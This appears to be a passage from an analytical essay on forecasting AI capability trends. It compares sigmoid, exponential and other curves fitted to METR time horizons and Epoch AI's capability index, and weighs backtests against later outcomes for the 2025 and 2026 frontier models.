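This comparison favours the sigmoid. It scores the curves on the same 15 models used to fit them, which helps the sigmoid because it has three parameters and the exponential has two. It also scores both curves on the raw horizons, which Ge and colleagues used to fit their sigmoid, while METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms. Ge and colleagues acknowledge all of this and call the comparison unfair.

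Scoring in minutes also gives nearly all the weight to recent models. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 5 minutes, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had one of 162 minutes. If a curve predicts double the actual horizon for both, its squared error is about 900 times as large for the later model. The sigmoid can therefore score well by fitting the last few models closely, even if it is badly wrong about the early ones.

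A sigmoid is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, so we can estimate the ceiling from the horizon at this sigmoid's inflection point, 6 June 2025. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 91 minutes in April 2025, and Grok 4 had one of 110 minutes in July. A straight line between them gives 103 minutes on 6 June, so the ceiling is about 205 minutes, or 3.4 hours. A sigmoid with this ceiling and inflection point that passes through GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a mean squared error of about 26, so it must be close to the published curve. It gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 20 seconds.

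Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the data. METR's estimate for it, 4 hours 49 minutes, was already above the ceiling, although the lower end of the estimate's interval was not. METR later estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

These later values come from a different set of tasks. In January 2026, METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose from 137 minutes to 214. Raising the ceiling in the same proportion gives 5.3 hours, still less than half of METR's estimate for Opus 4.6. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so we know that Mythos Preview passed the ceiling but not by how much.

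The exponential was also too low, but by less than the other curve. If horizons had doubled every 4.6 months after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, they would have reached about 4 hours when Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, or about 6 hours on the new tasks.

Ge and colleagues consider continued exponential growth plausible and did not claim to have shown that progress was levelling off. They say that data alone can't rule out either future. This is still true even though their particular curve failed, because a sigmoid with a high enough ceiling can fit the later models too. As with Goodman's riddle, any record is compatible with a plateau that starts late enough.

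They also offer a reason to expect a plateau. In a second model, a system's horizon is the product of its basic ability and a boost from reasoning, each following its own sigmoid. They estimate that basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would do so in June 2026. Growth then stops unless another breakthrough sustains it. This model is more useful than the single sigmoid because a forecaster can use it to decide what to look for.

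To support it, they prove that a product of several staggered sigmoids grows exponentially at first and levels off after the last inflection point. But in the simplified version they analyse, growth can only slow down. With three sigmoids, the logarithm of capability rises at a rate of 3, then about 2, then about 1, and then hardly at all. The theorem therefore can't account for faster growth after 2024, although the model they fitted can, because it multiplies basic ability by 1 plus a reasoning term that is zero for AI models without reasoning.

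The second model's forecasts stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then fall below it. METR's current tasks can't show which forecast is right, because by the forecast period the best AI models had already reached the limit of what those tasks can measure.

### Forecasts made before the outcome

Forecasts written in advance avoid the problem of hindsight, and simulated ones avoid part of it. Ho and colleagues simulated a forecast as if made in September 2024 by extending a straight line through the records up to then. They report that this forecast slightly underestimated the next year's progress, probably because of reasoning models.

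The same exercise produces a larger error on the ECI. A line through the records up to August 2024 rises by 8.3 points a year and reaches 140.3 by the release of GPT-5, which scored 150. That gap equals more than seven months of growth at the rate since then. The forecast was already 7 points too low when o1 came out, three and a half months after the forecast origin.

Ho and colleagues also made a real forecast, for October 2028, by extending their whole frontier series at 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). They calculated the interval on the assumption that a single line is the right curve. But when they allowed for a break in the trend, they estimated growth since April 2024 at 0.69 units a year, which is outside that interval.

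Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) took a different approach in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They chose a forecasting method by backtest and then published its predictions for AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a code editor. They compared six methods on 38 language models and six benchmarks. Each method predicted benchmark scores from a model's training compute or release date, some directly and others by first predicting a general measure of ability.

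One such measure was the model's Elo rating, which comes from users choosing between two models' answers. The other, called PC-1, is the single score that best summarises a model's results across benchmarks. The table shows the typical error for record-setting models, in percentage points:

| Route to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
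| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Pimpale and colleagues used the second-best method, from release date through Elo, because almost every leading model has a public Elo rating and many lack the benchmark scores needed for PC-1. That choice was reasonable given the missing scores and the small difference between 8.2 and 9.5.

The bigger problem is that Pimpale and colleagues' backtest differed from their forecasts. Some of the test periods were only two months long, but the forecasts, published in February 2025, extended to early 2027. The backtest also used benchmarks such as science questions and competition mathematics, while the forecasts were about agents. Pimpale and colleagues point out that they had little evidence about longer horizons.

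For SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, they forecast that the best agents would solve 87% by January 2026. For the same models in a simple setup, without special prompts or extra computing, they forecast 54%. The 33-point gap is much larger than any difference between the methods in the backtest. A forecaster had to predict how much effort developers would put into their agents, and the backtest didn't help with that.

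Their method also assumed that a perfect agent would score 100%. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found that at least 59% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. These make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, so an agent that solved every problem correctly might score only about 84%. Backtests on other benchmarks could not have revealed the faulty tests in this one.

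They also forecast when agents would match human experts on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks. Their central estimate was December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Because the record is short, that interval of almost eight years is a better summary of the forecast than the central date.

### The 2025 trend in 2026

Epoch AI's analysis of December 2025 allows a cleaner check, because its scores predate all the models released in 2026. The table extends several curves fitted to its 17 record-setting models, the last of which was Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025:

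| Curve | 18 May 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 18 November 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single line | 156.2 | 159.5 | 172.6 |
| Reasoning models only | 160.3 | 164.3 | 180.6 |
| Two connected lines | 162.0 | 166.5 | 185.2 |
| Quadratic | 162.3 | 167.6 | 191.8 |
| Hyperbola | 164.3 | 171.0 | 208.1 |
| Actual record | 161.7 | 167 | |

GPT-6 Astra set the September record with a score of 167, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published that month. The forecast from the two connected lines, with slopes of 8.3 and 15.5 points a year, was half a point too low. Treating the faster growth after 2024 as a temporary surge and continuing from Gemini 3 Pro at the old slope would have given 160.6, about six points too low. The faster growth therefore lasted for at least another nine months.

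Epoch AI re-estimated the index between December and September, so the forecasts and the outcome are on slightly different scales. Both versions fix the scale with the same two models, and none of the records from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro moved by more than 1.3 points. By comparison, the forecast from the single line was more than 7 points too low.

Choosing among the faster curves is much harder. In September, the quadratic was about as accurate as the connected lines, and because Epoch AI rounded Astra's score to a whole number, we can't tell which was closer. Before Astra's release, Epoch AI calculated a 90% range of 162.0 to 170.8 for a new record on that date. That range includes the forecasts from the reasoning line, the connected lines and the quadratic.

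A more recent result favours faster growth. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, above what the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted. The newsletter writer Zvi reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched that score, so the result probably isn't a fluke of one model.

For 11 November, when *The Epoch Brief* came out, the connected lines give 169.5, the quadratic 171.2 and the hyperbola 175.7. Someone who ranked the curves on that day alone would pick the hyperbola, which had been the worst of the faster curves in September. But some of the rise may come from Epoch AI's change of statistical method in November, so switching curves before seeing the older models' scores under the new method would be rash.

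### Six months and two years

Epoch AI chose its curves by their accuracy over six months, but many people want forecasts for the next few years. In the table, the four faster curves differ by 4 points after six months and by more than 27 after two years. In Ho and colleagues' conversion to METR's scale, about 4.5 points on the ECI correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, so the time horizons the curves predict differ by a factor of less than 2 after six months and about 70 after two years.

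The connected lines and the quadratic show the problem most clearly. Their forecasts for May 2026 differ by 0.3 points. Individual records are often several points away from a trend, so a six-month backtest would need very many independent periods to tell the two methods apart. After two years, the forecasts differ by 6.6 points, and the gap keeps growing.

Choosing a family of curves doesn't settle the forecast either. The hyperbola in the table becomes infinite in 2032. One that becomes infinite two years later fits the 17 records almost as well, but its forecast for November 2027 is 197 instead of 208. Nobody should believe either date literally, since no benchmark score can represent infinite capability. (The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that equal steps on the ECI don't represent equal gains in ability anyway.)

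The forecaster could instead backtest at a horizon of two years. But for reasoning models, the earliest possible origin is September 2024, so only one test period has finished. At that origin there was only one release date, which isn't enough to fit even a straight line.

She can learn more by asking why growth has been fast. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a large share of compute spending. Until then, developers can increase spending on reinforcement learning much faster than their total budgets. The faster curves in the table don't include this slowdown, and their backtest scores would be the same whether or not it was coming. A forecaster who finds the argument convincing could use the reasoning line for the next six months and a lower growth rate after that. She could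 also check spending on reinforcement learning long before the two-year forecasts can be scored.
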